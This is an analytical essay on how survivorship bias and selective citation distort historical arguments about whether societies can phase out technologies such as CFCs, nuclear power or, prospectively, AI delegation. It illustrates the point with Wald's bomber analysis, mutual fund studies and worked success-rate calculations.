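# Survivorship bias in historical arguments that societies can reverse a technology

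## The argument from abandoned technologies

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group from the members that passed a filter, when passing depends on the outcome under study. Someone who estimates a new restaurant's chances by interviewing the owners of restaurants that are still open will be too hopeful, because the interviews miss the owners who went bankrupt. Historical arguments about technology can contain the same error. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), people often cite technologies that societies banned, restricted or gave up, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans, as evidence that societies could pull back from AI too. Most of the cases they cite are successes, and they seldom mention bans that stalled or that a later government repealed. Other writers have listed mostly failures and reached the opposite view.

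Much of what is at stake is delegation to AI, which means giving an AI system a task or decision that people used to handle, in one organisation or across a society. For example, a company with thousands of job applicants lets an AI system read the applications and choose whom to interview. In the first month, the company can reverse this by giving the applications back to its recruiters. Five years later, the recruiters may have left, nobody has trained replacements, the budget assumes a smaller department, and rival firms fill their vacancies in days. The company is still entitled to take the task back, but doing so has become slow and expensive.

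### Why delegation might be hard to undo

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend this worry from single organisations to the economy, culture and the state. They argue that even incremental progress in AI could bring "an effectively irreversible loss of human influence over crucial societal systems", and they describe the resulting disempowerment as "global and permanent". This can happen without any AI system seizing power, as long as companies, governments and individuals follow their ordinary incentives.

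Their argument starts from why economies and governments serve people. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, through votes, strikes and decisions about what to buy. The larger reason, in their view, is that these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them reasonably content. If AI systems take over the work, that pressure on the government weakens. Deliberate steering weakens too, because a strike has little force when the employer can use AI workers instead, and households that earn less have less to spend.

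Several mechanisms would then make it hard to take the work back. Firms that insist on close human oversight would lose ground to firms that do not, and possibly become uncompetitive. People and employers would stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. Companies that profit from AI would use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion in its favour. Kulveit and colleagues propose legal limits, such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect these to "serve mostly as stopgaps", because the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it. Countries that accept the sacrifice may also fall behind those that refuse it.

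Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene now. The irreversibility they fear comes later, once delegation has weakened people's ability to correct course, so a firm that drops its hiring software this year does not contradict them.

Their scenario also needs AI to keep advancing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including this one, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. The historical reply challenges this assumption. Societies have halted, slowed and abandoned technologies before, often against strong economic interests, so on this view nobody should assume that AI will only ever advance and spread.

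### The published lists

Katja Grace, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, gave one of the fullest versions of this argument in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), which argues against the idea that slowing a technology would be radical and unheard-of. She lists technologies that she guesses have substantial economic value, but whose research or uptake has gone far more slowly than it could have because of concerns about safety or ethics. Her first example is medical research. She says the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A killed 500,000 people a year. The list also includes nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering, gene drives, human cloning, new recreational drugs and several classes of weapon. She concludes that deliberate slowing, even out of probably excessive caution, is "commonplace".

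Most of the examples listed by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI models, are international agreements. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* names the Montreal Protocol, which banned CFC production, and the conventions on biological weapons, chemical weapons and weather warfare. It also names the Outer Space Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the 2005 United Nations declaration on human cloning. It cites the abolition of slavery as an earlier victory over strong short-term economic incentives. The group concedes that some attempts at treaties failed, but it names none and answers only that everything that ever happened had a first time.

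Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a long global ban on advanced AI development, take their examples mainly from domestic regulation. On the book's website, *Can a technology really be stopped?* begins with uranium enrichment, which private companies may carry out only under government oversight. It then lists drugs, medical devices, housing, nuclear power, broadcasting, childcare and the licensing exams that every American state requires of hairdressers. Yudkowsky and Soares consider much of this regulation excessive, and say that the United States "essentially destroyed its own nuclear power industry". They argue that governments clearly can obstruct a technology and might as well obstruct a lethal one. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the same site, they cite the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons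 as partial precedents for monitoring and enforcement.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind and now head of Microsoft AI, draws the opposite lesson from history. In *The Coming Wave*, first published in 2023, Suleyman and Bhaskar describe a "seemingly immutable law" by which almost every foundational technology becomes cheaper, easier to use and widespread. Charlie Harrison, who studied protest movements against technologies, summarised their evidence in *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023) in order to dispute it. According to Harrison, the book's examples of failed resistance include the Ottoman Empire, which had no printing press until 1727, the Japanese shogunate, which shut out the world for almost 300 years, and imperial China, which refused British manufactured technology. The book concludes that "none of it worked", since all three societies eventually had to adopt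 the new technologies. Modern bans have done little better. States routinely violate the ban on chemical weapons, and nuclear weapons are at best a partial exception, largely because they are so hard to build. A chapter summary on the blog survival8, *The Real Problem Isn't Invention. It's Containment (Ch3)* (2026), lists the Montreal Protocol among efforts that the book treats as partial and often reactive. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* discusses another well-known defeat, that of the Luddites, who opposed industrial machinery.

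Both sides therefore cite some of the same cases. PauseAI calls the nuclear treaties an incredible achievement, while Suleyman sees them as a fragile exception. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, published by AI Impacts, which also published Grace's essay, calls the evidence mixed because about ten countries have nuclear weapons but far more could have built them.

The Ottoman case is even shakier. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, found that the Ottomans waited almost three centuries to sanction printing in Ottoman Turkish, although they adopted military technology quickly. Suleyman counts this as a failure of restraint because printing came eventually. Harrison counts it as evidence that restraint can last a long time, and asks whether "the long run" means a year, a decade or 300 years. The ban may be partly a legend. Marginal Revolution's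 *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023) reproduces the abstract of an essay that contrasts scholars' belief in a ban with the surviving documents. If no sultan banned printing, the case is an example of neither failed nor successful restraint.

### Restraint and phase-out

Most of these authors are arguing about whether anyone can halt the development of AI, not whether a society could withdraw AI that it already uses. Grace wants to slow progress, redirect research, or stop some categories of work until researchers can show that they are safe. Yudkowsky and Soares say outright that "ChatGPT wouldn't have to go away". PauseAI argues that regulating AI should be easier than it looks because its campaign leaves alone the products that people "already enjoy and use regularly". That is a reasonable argument for a pause, but it implies that withdrawing products already in use is harder, which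 weakens the same list as evidence that delegation can be undone.

Restraint is a decision not to develop or adopt a technology that is not yet in wide use. A phase-out is a deliberate effort to end or sharply cut the use of a technology, substance or practice already in use. Under restraint, people forgo something they have never had, whereas in a phase-out they lose something around which they have arranged their work, their purchases and often their livelihoods. Undoing delegation to AI would be a phase-out.

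Suleyman (2023), in *Technology's unintended consequences require a "containment" solution. But how?*, defines containment as the ability to control, limit and if necessary close down technologies "at any stage of their development or deployment". His claim therefore covers technologies already in use. His older examples, however, are refusals to let a technology in, so they provide little evidence about how hard it is to remove one.

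Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, makes one of the few arguments based on a product already in widespread use. In *AI dominance is not inevitable*, republished by ThePrint, he recalls that smartphones and social media had come to seem like a fact of life until evidence of harm to teenagers accumulated and American school districts began to ban phones. "What seemed fixed turned out to be alterable," he writes. The example is close to delegation in kind but small in scale, since pupils get their phones back after school.

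Harrison also addresses the question more closely than most. He looked for technologies that had commercial and strategic backing similar to AI's and had drawn organised protests, then spent a few hours on each. Two of his cases are phase-outs of products in civilian use. He estimates that protests raised the probability of Germany's exit from nuclear power by 10 to 30 percentage points and the probability of the early national bans on CFCs by 5 to 25.

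The table sorts the main cases that these authors offer as evidence that societies can say no.

| Case | Cited by | Kind | Who already relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Grace, PauseAI | Restraint | Nobody |
| Geoengineering | Grace, Harrison | Restraint | Nobody |
| Weapons of mass destruction in orbit | PauseAI | Restraint | Nobody |
| Genetically modified crops in Europe | Harrison | Mostly restraint | Few people |
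| Nuclear weapons | Grace, PauseAI, Harrison | Mostly restraint; phase-out in Kazakhstan | Some armed forces |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Grace, PauseAI | Both | Some armed forces |
| Nuclear power | Grace, Yudkowsky and Soares, Harrison | Both | Electricity users |
| CFCs | PauseAI, Harrison | Phase-out | Households and industry |
| Phones in schools | Eisikovits | Phase-out in one setting | Pupils and parents |

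Nuclear energy is the only one of the ten kinds of technology on Grace's list that large numbers of civilians clearly depended on when governments turned against it. The Montreal Protocol is the only one of the eight treaties, declarations and bodies on PauseAI's list that concerns such a product. Most of the examples from Yudkowsky and Soares fall outside both categories, because rules such as licensing exams for hairdressers do not reduce a society's dependence on the service. Together, the three lists include only two technologies that people depended on in this way, nuclear power and CFCs, with slavery as a third case if a practice counts. Another reader might classify a borderline entry such as fracking differently, but the total would stay small.

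Even nuclear power is only partly an example of a phase-out. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a collection last revised in 2023, lists as resistance to it the cancellation of a planned American plant at Bodega Bay in 1964, an Italian referendum in 1987 and Germany's decision in 2011 to shut its reactors. The Bodega Bay plant had not been built, so cancelling it was restraint rather than a phase-out, which involves closing a working plant.

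The collection includes only cases in which someone seemingly had a large incentive to pursue a technology and did not. That is a sensible way to find examples for study, but it excludes any technology that opponents tried and failed to stop.

### Three conclusions a list might support

Readers can draw at least three conclusions from a list of abandoned technologies: that reversal is possible, that it is common, or that it happens under certain conditions. Writers who cite such lists move between these conclusions with little warning. To deny that restraint is radical, Grace needs only to show that it happens, but she also calls it "commonplace", which is a claim about frequency. PauseAI likewise says both that past agreements show a treaty is possible and that such agreements have been quite common throughout history.

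If even one society depended on a technology, decided to stop using it and did so, then reversal is possible, however many other attempts failed. CFCs are the case usually proposed. Citing only successes is therefore a valid way to refute the claim that no society can ever reverse a technology.

The proof shows only that some technology was reversible, which Kulveit and colleagues never denied. They think AI, unlike earlier technologies, would replace the people that economies and states depend on. However badly these systems behaved in the past, they write, they still relied on people, who kept some influence for that reason. CFCs could not replace the officials who drafted the rules on them, the inspectors who enforced those rules or the voters behind both. Past phase-outs took place in societies that still had the means to reverse a technology, so another twentieth-century success would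 not settle the disputed question of whether those means would survive widespread delegation to AI.

To show that reversal is common, an author needs to count the failed attempts as well as the successes. Ten successful phase-outs would be a success rate of 83 per cent if societies attempted twelve, but only 2 per cent if they attempted 500. A reader cannot tell from the ten cases, however well researched, which rate is nearer the truth.

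Grace's partial answer is that the world "barely pursues any technologies" and that economic forces are weaker than people think. She points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. This example of neglect suggests that technologies can be slow to start, but it doesn't show how often governments manage to remove one that is already established.

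Lists of failures have the same weakness. A reviewer for Raspberry Pi Magazine called Suleyman's examples "cherry-picked", and neither a handful of failed refusals nor a handful of treaties can establish whether technologies normally spread. Suleyman himself does not believe containment is impossible, and he ends his opening chapter by insisting that "containment must be possible".

The claim that reversal happens under certain conditions is the most useful of the three to anyone planning a policy, and it requires the most evidence. Among the lessons Harrison draws from his cases is that "warning shots" matter. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the discovery of the ozone hole and the Fukushima reactor accident each helped the protests that followed. He may well be right, but successes alone cannot show it. Suppose that 8 out of 10 successful phase-outs came after a disaster, and that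 80 out of 100 failed ones did too. Then 8 of the 88 attempts that followed a disaster succeeded, as did 2 of the 22 others, a success rate of 9 per cent in both groups. If only 10 of the 100 failures had followed a disaster, the rates would be 44 per cent with a disaster and 2 per cent without one. The successes are the same in both scenarios, so telling the scenarios apart requires data on the failures.

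## Survivorship bias and which way it runs

The best-known illustration of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. In the popular version of the story, American commanders plan to armour their bombers' fuselages because returning planes have the most bullet holes there. Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, tells them to armour the engines instead. Few returning planes have damaged engines because so many planes hit there crashed.

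Much of this may be legend. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found little documentary support beyond a memoir by Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis and the technical memoranda that Wald wrote around 1943. The memoir's two relevant passages are vague and don't mention Wald, and the memoranda contain no advice on where to put armour. A separate note by Wallis does confirm the outline. The military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes, and Wald devised methods for estimating how vulnerable each part was.

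The memoranda are more useful than the legend because they set out the information needed to correct the bias. Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, starts from the number of planes that left and the number that returned with no hits, one hit, two hits and so on. In one invented example, 400 bombers leave and 359 return: 240 with no hits, 68 with one, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Wald assumes that enemy fire caused every loss, so the enemy must have hit the 41 planes that did not return as well as the 119 that returned damaged, or 160 in all. He also assumes that each hit is equally dangerous, however many the plane has already taken.

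Let *q* be the probability that a plane survives a single hit. The 68 planes that returned with one hit are a fraction *q* of the planes that the enemy would have hit exactly once if the bullets had been harmless, so dividing 68 by *q* gives that larger number. Dividing 29 by *q*², 12 by *q*³ and 10 by *q*⁴ does the same for planes with more hits. The four results have to add up to 160, which makes *q* about 0.85.

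Wald then estimates how dangerous a hit is to each part of the plane. The returning bombers have 202 hits, including 39 on the engines and 78 on the fuselage. The engines make up 27 per cent of the plane's surface, so they should have about 54 hits if bullets land evenly. From this shortfall Wald calculates that a plane has a 61 per cent chance of surviving a hit to the engines, compared with 95 per cent for the fuselage.

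He also proved that nobody could work this out from the returning planes alone. If every hole on them is in one area, the enemy may never have hit the rest of the plane, or every plane hit elsewhere may have gone down. To tell which had happened, Wald needed to know how hits were spread over all planes, including the lost ones. He suggested working this out from the dispersion of the guns or by firing dummy bullets at a plane.

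A list of abandoned technologies gives a reader less information than Wald had. He knew how many planes had left, but a list of ten successful phase-outs rarely includes the number of attempts.

### The funds that closed

Researchers have measured survivorship bias in mutual funds, which pool many people's savings and invest them, usually in shares or bonds. Companies tend to close their worst funds or merge them into better ones, so averaging the past returns of today's funds gives too high a figure. In *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996) avoided this by following every fund that existed at the end of 1976, even through mergers.

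*Mutual Fund Survivorship* (2002), by Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, covers a larger set of 2,071 American share funds that operated at some point between 1962 and 1995. By the end, 725 had disappeared, and these had performed about 4 per cent a year worse than the survivors. Leaving out the closed funds raised the average annual return by only 0.07 percentage points in one-year samples, but by about one percentage point in samples longer than 15 years.

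The error grows with the length of the sample because companies seem to judge a fund on several years of returns. By the end of a long sample, a surviving fund's early returns have counted towards several decisions about whether to close it, while its latest return has counted towards only one. Carhart and colleagues show mathematically that if companies closed funds after a single bad year, the error would be the same in short and long samples.

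Lists of old laws probably have a similar bias. A ban from the 1930s that is still in force has outlasted many more changes of government than a ban from 2020, so a list of long-standing bans is likely to make bans look more durable than a list of recent ones would.

Even this unusually complete database has no returns for 53 of the vanished funds, often because they were too small to appear in any published source. Carhart and colleagues therefore think their comparison understates the bias. Small failures are presumably hard to find in the history of technology too. A town that bans a product and drops the ban a year later may leave little record beyond the minutes of two council meetings.

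### Related errors

In the aircraft and fund examples, the failures had disappeared before researchers began their work. Researchers can also create the problem by choosing cases according to their outcome. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, examined a popular theory that repressing labour helps developing economies grow. Scholars had based it on Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew quickly under governments that tightly controlled workers.

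Geddes scored developing countries from 1, where unions were free and strikes fairly common, to 4, where the government banned or controlled unions, prevented strikes or allowed severe violence against workers. She compared these scores with growth in income per person between 1960 and 1982. Among East Asian countries alone, repression appeared to account for more than half of the variation in growth. Across all the developing countries she scored, it accounted for 7 per cent, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. Governments of slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as those of fast-growing ones. Geddes did not claim to have disproved the theory that repressing labour helps growth, because comparing two variables leaves out too much, but the pattern that had persuaded people of it did not hold in the wider sample.

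The East Asian result illustrates a less obvious form of selection. Scholars who specialise in the region have not chosen countries for their growth, but growth there was unusually high, so the effect is much the same as if they had. A study of only phase-outs under international treaties could have the same bias if governments tend to sign treaties about products that are easy to replace.

Choosing cases by outcome is easier to correct than survivorship bias. Geddes could look up the slow-growing countries in World Bank tables, whereas Wald could not inspect a bomber that had crashed in Germany. Choosing cases by outcome is also common in studies of technology. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws general lessons from three cases chosen because people held a valuable technology back.

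Political scientists have disagreed about how far this criticism applies. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article about selection bias in qualitative research, accepts that the problem matters even to researchers who do not want to generalise beyond their cases. It adds that misunderstandings about the outcome under study sometimes stall the debate. Close study of a few successes can still show the steps by which a government removed a product, but not how often such steps work.

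Jerker Denrell, who studies organisations, examined a mixture of both errors in *Vicarious Learning, Under-Sampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Managers learn by watching other firms, but many failed firms no longer exist, and books and the business press tend to cover the most successful survivors. Managers therefore see some failures but too few, which Denrell calls an undersampling of failure.

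As a result, risky practices look better than they are. Suppose 100 cautious firms all break even, while half of 100 bold firms gain 50 per cent and the other half lose 50 per cent and close. The two groups have the same average result, but the bold firms still open have gained 50 per cent and the cautious ones nothing. According to Krakovsky (2004), Denrell had the idea at a seminar where a speaker praised serial entrepreneurs for their persistence and ability to win over sceptics. He reflected that people also need these qualities to fail spectacularly. Sudden bans may be similar. If they tend either to work quickly or to collapse, a history of only the bans that worked will make suddenness look wise.

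Hindsight bias is people's tendency, once they know an outcome, to think it was more predictable than it was. Denrell gives a related example, in which observers call a gamble visionary if it succeeds and reckless if it fails. Finding the missing cases does not remove hindsight bias, because a historian with a complete list of phase-outs could still conclude that a successful ban had been bound to succeed.

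### How citation changes a success rate

The effect of uneven citation on a success rate is simple to calculate. Suppose that authorities have formally decided on *N* phase-outs, and that a share *p* of these attempts reached their own stated aims. Writers cite a successful attempt with probability *s* and a failed one with probability *f*. On average they will cite *N* × *p* × *s* successes and *N* × (1 − *p*) × *f* failures. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds of success among the cited cases:

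odds among cited cases = *p* / (1 − *p*) × *s* / *f*

The true odds of success are *p* / (1 − *p*). If one attempt succeeds for every four that fail, the true odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25, and the success rate is 20 per cent. The citation ratio, *s* / *f*, is how many times more likely writers are to cite a successful attempt than a failed one. So the odds of success among cited cases equal the true odds multiplied by the citation ratio.

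If 20 of 100 attempts to reverse a technology succeeded, and writers cite half of the successes and one in twenty of the failures, they will cite 10 successes and 4 failures. Successes are then cited at 10 times the rate of failures (a citation ratio of 10), and a reader will find that 71 per cent of the cited cases succeeded, when the true figure for all attempts is 20 per cent.

The error can also make success look rarer than it is. Suppose 50 of the 100 attempts succeeded, but writers cite only 5 of the successes and 25 of the failures. A reader of those 30 cases will conclude that about 17 per cent of attempts succeed, although the true figure is 50 per cent.

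The table gives the percentage of cited cases that are successes for other combinations.

| True success rate | Failures 5 times likelier to be cited | Both equally likely | Successes 3 times likelier | Successes 10 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 5% | 14% | 34% |
| 20% | 5% | 20% | 43% | 71% |
| 50% | 17% | 50% | 75% | 91% |
| 80% | 44% | 80% | 92% | 98% |

A longer list is no more accurate than a short one if writers compile both in the same way, because *N* does not appear in the formula. The total number of cases writers overlook does not matter either. If they missed 99 per cent of the successes and 99 per cent of the failures, the citation ratio would be 1 and the cited cases would give the right rate, apart from chance.

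The row for a true rate of 50 per cent shows that one author could find a success rate of 91 per cent and another 17 per cent in the same history, without either getting a fact wrong. This could happen with the published lists, because the citation ratio is specific to an author or literature, and PauseAI's may differ from Suleyman's.

If we knew how many times more likely a success is to be cited than a failure, we could divide the odds of success in a list of cited cases by that ratio to estimate the true odds. If nine out of ten cited cases are successes, the odds in the list are 9 to 1. With a citation ratio of 10, the true odds would be 0.9 to 1, a success rate of 47 per cent. With a ratio of 50, the rate would be 15 per cent.

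Wald's calculation has the same form. His returning planes had 0.5 engine hits for every fuselage hit. Given the surface areas, the ratio for all planes should have been 0.78. Dividing 0.5 by 0.78 gives 0.64, the chance of surviving an engine hit relative to a fuselage hit. Wald knew the true proportions and used them to calculate how strongly the filter favoured one kind of damage. With phase-outs, readers want to find the true proportions but don't know the strength of the filter, which they would need to calculate them.

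A list with no failures is harder to interpret, because the odds of success among its cases are infinite, and dividing them by any citation ratio leaves them infinite. A reader can still calculate how likely such a list would be. If the true success rate is 20 per cent and the citation ratio is 10, ten independently chosen cases would all be successes about 3 per cent of the time. If the ratio is 100, they would all be successes about 68 per cent of the time. A list of ten successes is therefore compatible with frequent failure if the author looked mainly for successes.

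### Lessons about causes

Uneven citation also distorts conclusions about why phase-outs succeed. A feature shared by nine in ten successful phase-outs does not explain their success if nine in ten failed ones share it too. The same problem applies to the "warning shots" that Harrison noticed. Crediting labour repression for growth in the fast-growing economies was an example of this mistake.

Adding some failures to the list helps only if writers cite them at the same rate in each group being compared. Suppose there have been 100 attempts under international treaties and 100 under national laws, and 20 of each succeeded. Writers cite 10 of the 20 successes in each group, but they cite only 4 of the 80 failed treaties and 20 of the 80 failed national laws. Among the cited cases, treaties succeed 10 times out of 14 and national laws 10 times out of 30. Treaties therefore appear more than twice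 as effective, at 71 per cent against 33 per cent, although the true success rate is 20 per cent for both.

A biased collection can still support some comparisons. Suppose that treaties do work better, that 40 per cent of them succeed compared with 20 per cent of national laws, and that the citation ratio is 10 for both. The cited cases will show success rates of 87 and 71 per cent, both far too high. But the odds of success will be 2.7 times as high for treaties among the cited cases, exactly as they are among all attempts, because multiplying both odds by 10 leaves their ratio unchanged. Medical researchers rely on this when they compare people who have a rare disease with people who do not, in numbers unrelated to how common the disease is. A historian who could not estimate how often phase-outs succeed might still learn which conditions favour them, if there were good reason to think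 that writers favoured successes equally whether or not those conditions were present.

### What people forget

So far the direction of the bias has been an assumption. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint succeeds, because they remember dangerous new weapons and the "visceral failures of arms control", while weapons that were proposed but never built become obscure. His examples include Edward Teller's plans for a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, which was never built. He also says that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered.

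Maas thinks his survey may undercount cases of restraint. Some abandoned projects left no public record, and some technologies are so absent today that nobody realises they were ever a serious option. When a state gives up a promising weapon because of its risks or costs, later observers may also decide that the weapon was never viable and that the state would have raced to build it if it had been, so they don't count the case as restraint. If Maas is right, the citation ratio for restraint is below 1, and the sceptics' impression that restraint usually fails could come from the missing cases.

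His evidence shows that unbuilt technologies are easy to overlook, but it is weaker on how often restraint works, partly because many of his examples involve no decision to hold back. The flying shuttle wasn't invented until 1733, after five thousand years of weaving, because nobody had seen the opportunity. In the 1900s, electric cars had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars, but they then declined, partly because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine. A full count of technologies that never spread would include many cases like these, so only some of the total would be due to restraint.

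Maas also writes that the record of restraint is imperfect, but better than rational self-interest would predict and often better than people at the time expected. That could be true whether restraint succeeds in 20 or 70 per cent of attempts.

Edgerton (1999) described a different blind spot in *From innovation to use*. He argued that most history of technology in the English-speaking world is really the history of innovation, and that scholars have confused the two. A historian who follows a machine from invention to first customers will usually stop before it becomes ordinary, and long before it disappears. In *The Shock of the Old*, Edgerton (2008) observed that in a history of what people use, technologies "disappear and reappear". In his review of the book, *How uses, not innovations, drive human technology*, Steven Shapin reported its claim that the technologies people notice most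 are often the ones that matter least in their lives.

Histories that confuse technology with invention also favour some countries over others. In *Creole technologies and global histories*, Edgerton noted that historians in many parts of the world hear that their countries have little or no technology. A list of phase-outs drawn from such histories would probably miss attempts in countries that imported most of their machines, whether or not the attempts worked.

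In *Technologies in Decline* (2023), a collection they co-edited, Koretsky and Stegmaier apply this criticism to the end of technologies. They say the question of how technologies decline is still fairly new because of an "innovation bias". They quote the sociologist Elizabeth Shove, who wrote in 2012 that innovation scholars had documented how technologies emerge and become established better than how they disappear, partly continue or return. In his chapter, Koretsky adds that scholars find decline unappealing because they associate it with failure. Interest has grown since, and another chapter reviews 868 publications on phase-outs. Historians are also widening their scope. In *Beyond Innovation and Use, or Why We Must Follow Technologies through Time*, Weber (2024) urges them to keep following a technology through its maintenance and repair.

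This neglect of decline is not enough to support Maas. Every successful phase-out is a case of decline, but historians of innovation also neglect failed phase-outs, in which an old product stays in use. If they overlook successes and failures equally, the citation ratio remains 1. The innovation bias explains why people know of so few phase-outs, but by itself it gives no reason to think that the known ones are unusually successful or unsuccessful.

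One of Koretsky's observations suggests that the bias may make writers less likely to cite successes. He says that researchers tend to confuse decline with substitution, in which a new product takes an old one's place. If so, they may credit a successful phase-out to the replacement. For instance, the end of the incandescent light bulb can easily be told as a story about better lamps, with no mention of the governments that banned the old ones.

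On the other hand, even specialists in decline seem to choose successes when they need an example. Koretsky and Stegmaier mention the ban on CFCs when they introduce past political efforts to remove technologies, and Koretsky's chapter names DDT, ozone-depleting aerosols and the incandescent bulb as evidence that such policies can work. But the editors warn that decline is neither linear nor irreversible, and they describe products that threaten to return as "zombie technology", citing the revival of coal power among their examples.

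### From restraint to phase-outs

Maas writes about restraint, and his main argument depends on the fact that an unbuilt technology leaves almost nothing behind. A phase-out concerns a technology people already used, so success and failure leave different traces.

| | What remains after a success | What remains after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | No product, and perhaps a file in an archive | A new weapon or product that anyone can see |
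| Phase-out | Memories of the product, old sales figures and a date when it ended | A product in ordinary use, as if nobody had tried to remove it |

Successful restraint is hard to see, but with phase-outs, the failures are more often hard to see. A shopper in a country that has repealed a ban sees the product on the shelf and has no reason to suspect that the government once prohibited it. A country that has completed its ban has older residents who remember the product and probably officials who are proud of having removed it. Maas's argument therefore does not carry over to phase-outs as it stands, and part of it points the opposite way.

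Secrecy also matters less for phase-outs. Many of the abandoned projects on Maas's list were military, and some may remain classified. A phase-out usually begins with a public decision, because an authority cannot tell people to stop using a product without announcing it. Unlike the crashed bombers that Wald could not examine, repealed laws are still in the archives, so somebody who searched old legislation could find most of the failures, even if nobody now remembers them.

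Two of Maas's other points apply better to phase-outs. In hindsight, people can discount a successful phase-out as easily as a successful act of restraint, because once a product has gone, they may say that it was already on its way out. They can also discount failures, if they decide that a repealed ban was only ever a gesture. It is hard to guess which mistake is more common. Phase-outs also include memorable failures. American prohibition of alcohol, repealed in 1933, is probably more famous than most bans that worked.

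The purpose of a list may matter more than any of this. A campaigner who wants to persuade a government that a ban is feasible has a reason to look for bans that worked. Denrell found the same habit among experts on business "best practices". When he asked whether they had also studied failures, they said they had not, because they were interested in success. A writer who wants to show that bans are futile has the opposite incentive, and Suleyman's examples of failed resistance are consistent with it.

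Writers who argue that AI can be controlled probably cite successful phase-outs more readily than failed ones, so their lists probably overstate the success rate. This is an inference from what each outcome leaves behind and from the writers' motives, since nobody cited here has measured the citation ratio of successful to failed phase-outs. That ratio could plausibly be closer to 1 in academic histories, and well below 1 in sceptical books.

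### How to measure the direction

To settle the question, researchers would need a sampling frame, which is a list of attempts compiled without regard to how they turned out. A register of legislation could provide one. Researchers could also use Elton and colleagues' method, which is to choose a year, list every phase-out that governments had decided on by then, and follow each one forward. They would record which attempts succeeded, then check how many of the successes and how many of the failures appear in a chosen body of writing, such as essays on whether governments can control AI. They should choose that writing in advance, because searching until a favourite case turned up would introduce another bias.

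Suppose the frame contained 200 attempts, of which 60 succeeded and 140 failed, and the essays mentioned 12 of the successes and 7 of the failures. Writers would then have cited 20 per cent of the successes and 5 per cent of the failures, a citation ratio of 4. Anyone relying on the essays would think that 63 per cent of attempts succeed, when the true figure is 30 per cent.

By this stage the researchers would already know the true success rate for their 200 attempts without needing the ratio. The ratio would still show whether the essays were too hopeful or too gloomy. It could also help correct lists by similar authors in areas where no register exists, but only by assuming that those authors choose their cases in the same way.

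With so few citations, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio in this example is wide, running from about 1.7 to 9.7. The whole interval lies above 1, so the researchers could be fairly confident that the essays favour successes, but they could not say whether writers were twice or nine times as likely to cite them. They would need far fewer cases to find the direction of the bias than to measure its size.

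## What counts as an attempt: tobacco

Researchers need a rule for what counts as an attempt before they can list attempts and follow them forward, because the success rate depends on how many failures the rule includes. Tobacco is a hard test of any rule because governments have restricted it in many ways, mostly without intending to end its use.

### How researchers define a phase-out

Most research on phase-outs concerns the environment, and its definitions vary. Rosenbloom and Rinscheid (2020), in *Deliberate decline*, treat phase-out as one of several forms of intentional decline, alongside divestment and destabilisation. Rinscheid, Rosenbloom and colleagues (2021), in *From terminating to transforming*, describe phase-outs as "governance interventions aimed at terminating" technologies, substances, processes or practices that people consider harmful. The intervention may be a ban, a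 tax, a performance standard or the removal of a subsidy. They also mention carmakers that have volunteered to stop making combustion engines.

*Phase-out*, a review of 870 publications by Trencher, Rinscheid and colleagues, uses a narrower definition, in which a policy has to end its target in successive steps. This excludes a ban, which has no steps, and a "phase-down", which aims only at a reduction. Some of the same researchers are less strict elsewhere. *The rise of phase-out as a critical decarbonisation approach* (Trencher, Rinscheid and colleagues, 2022) uses the phrase "gradual decline". *Decline by design* (Trencher, Duygan and colleagues, 2025) uses the wider term "decline policy" for any intervention "intended or expected" to reduce or end part of a carbon-intensive system. It identifies 233 such policies in ten high-emitting countries, including carbon taxes and targets for renewable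 electricity.

Under the strictest of these definitions, almost no tobacco policies would count as attempts. Most cigarette bans were not carried out in steps, and the review of 870 publications excluded phase-outs pursued for health reasons. A generational ban, which forbids sales to anyone born after a fixed date, does proceed in steps, because each year another age group reaches adulthood without the right to buy cigarettes. But its purpose is health, so the review would have excluded it too. If the 2025 definition were extended from carbon to tobacco, nearly every cigarette tax would count.

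None of these researchers was trying to calculate a success rate. The review counts publications rather than policies, and some of the targets in those publications, such as kerosene in aircraft, had never been subject to a phase-out policy. Neither motive nor pace should matter for a success rate, because a country has reversed a technology whether it gives up a product overnight to protect people's lungs or over 20 years for the climate.

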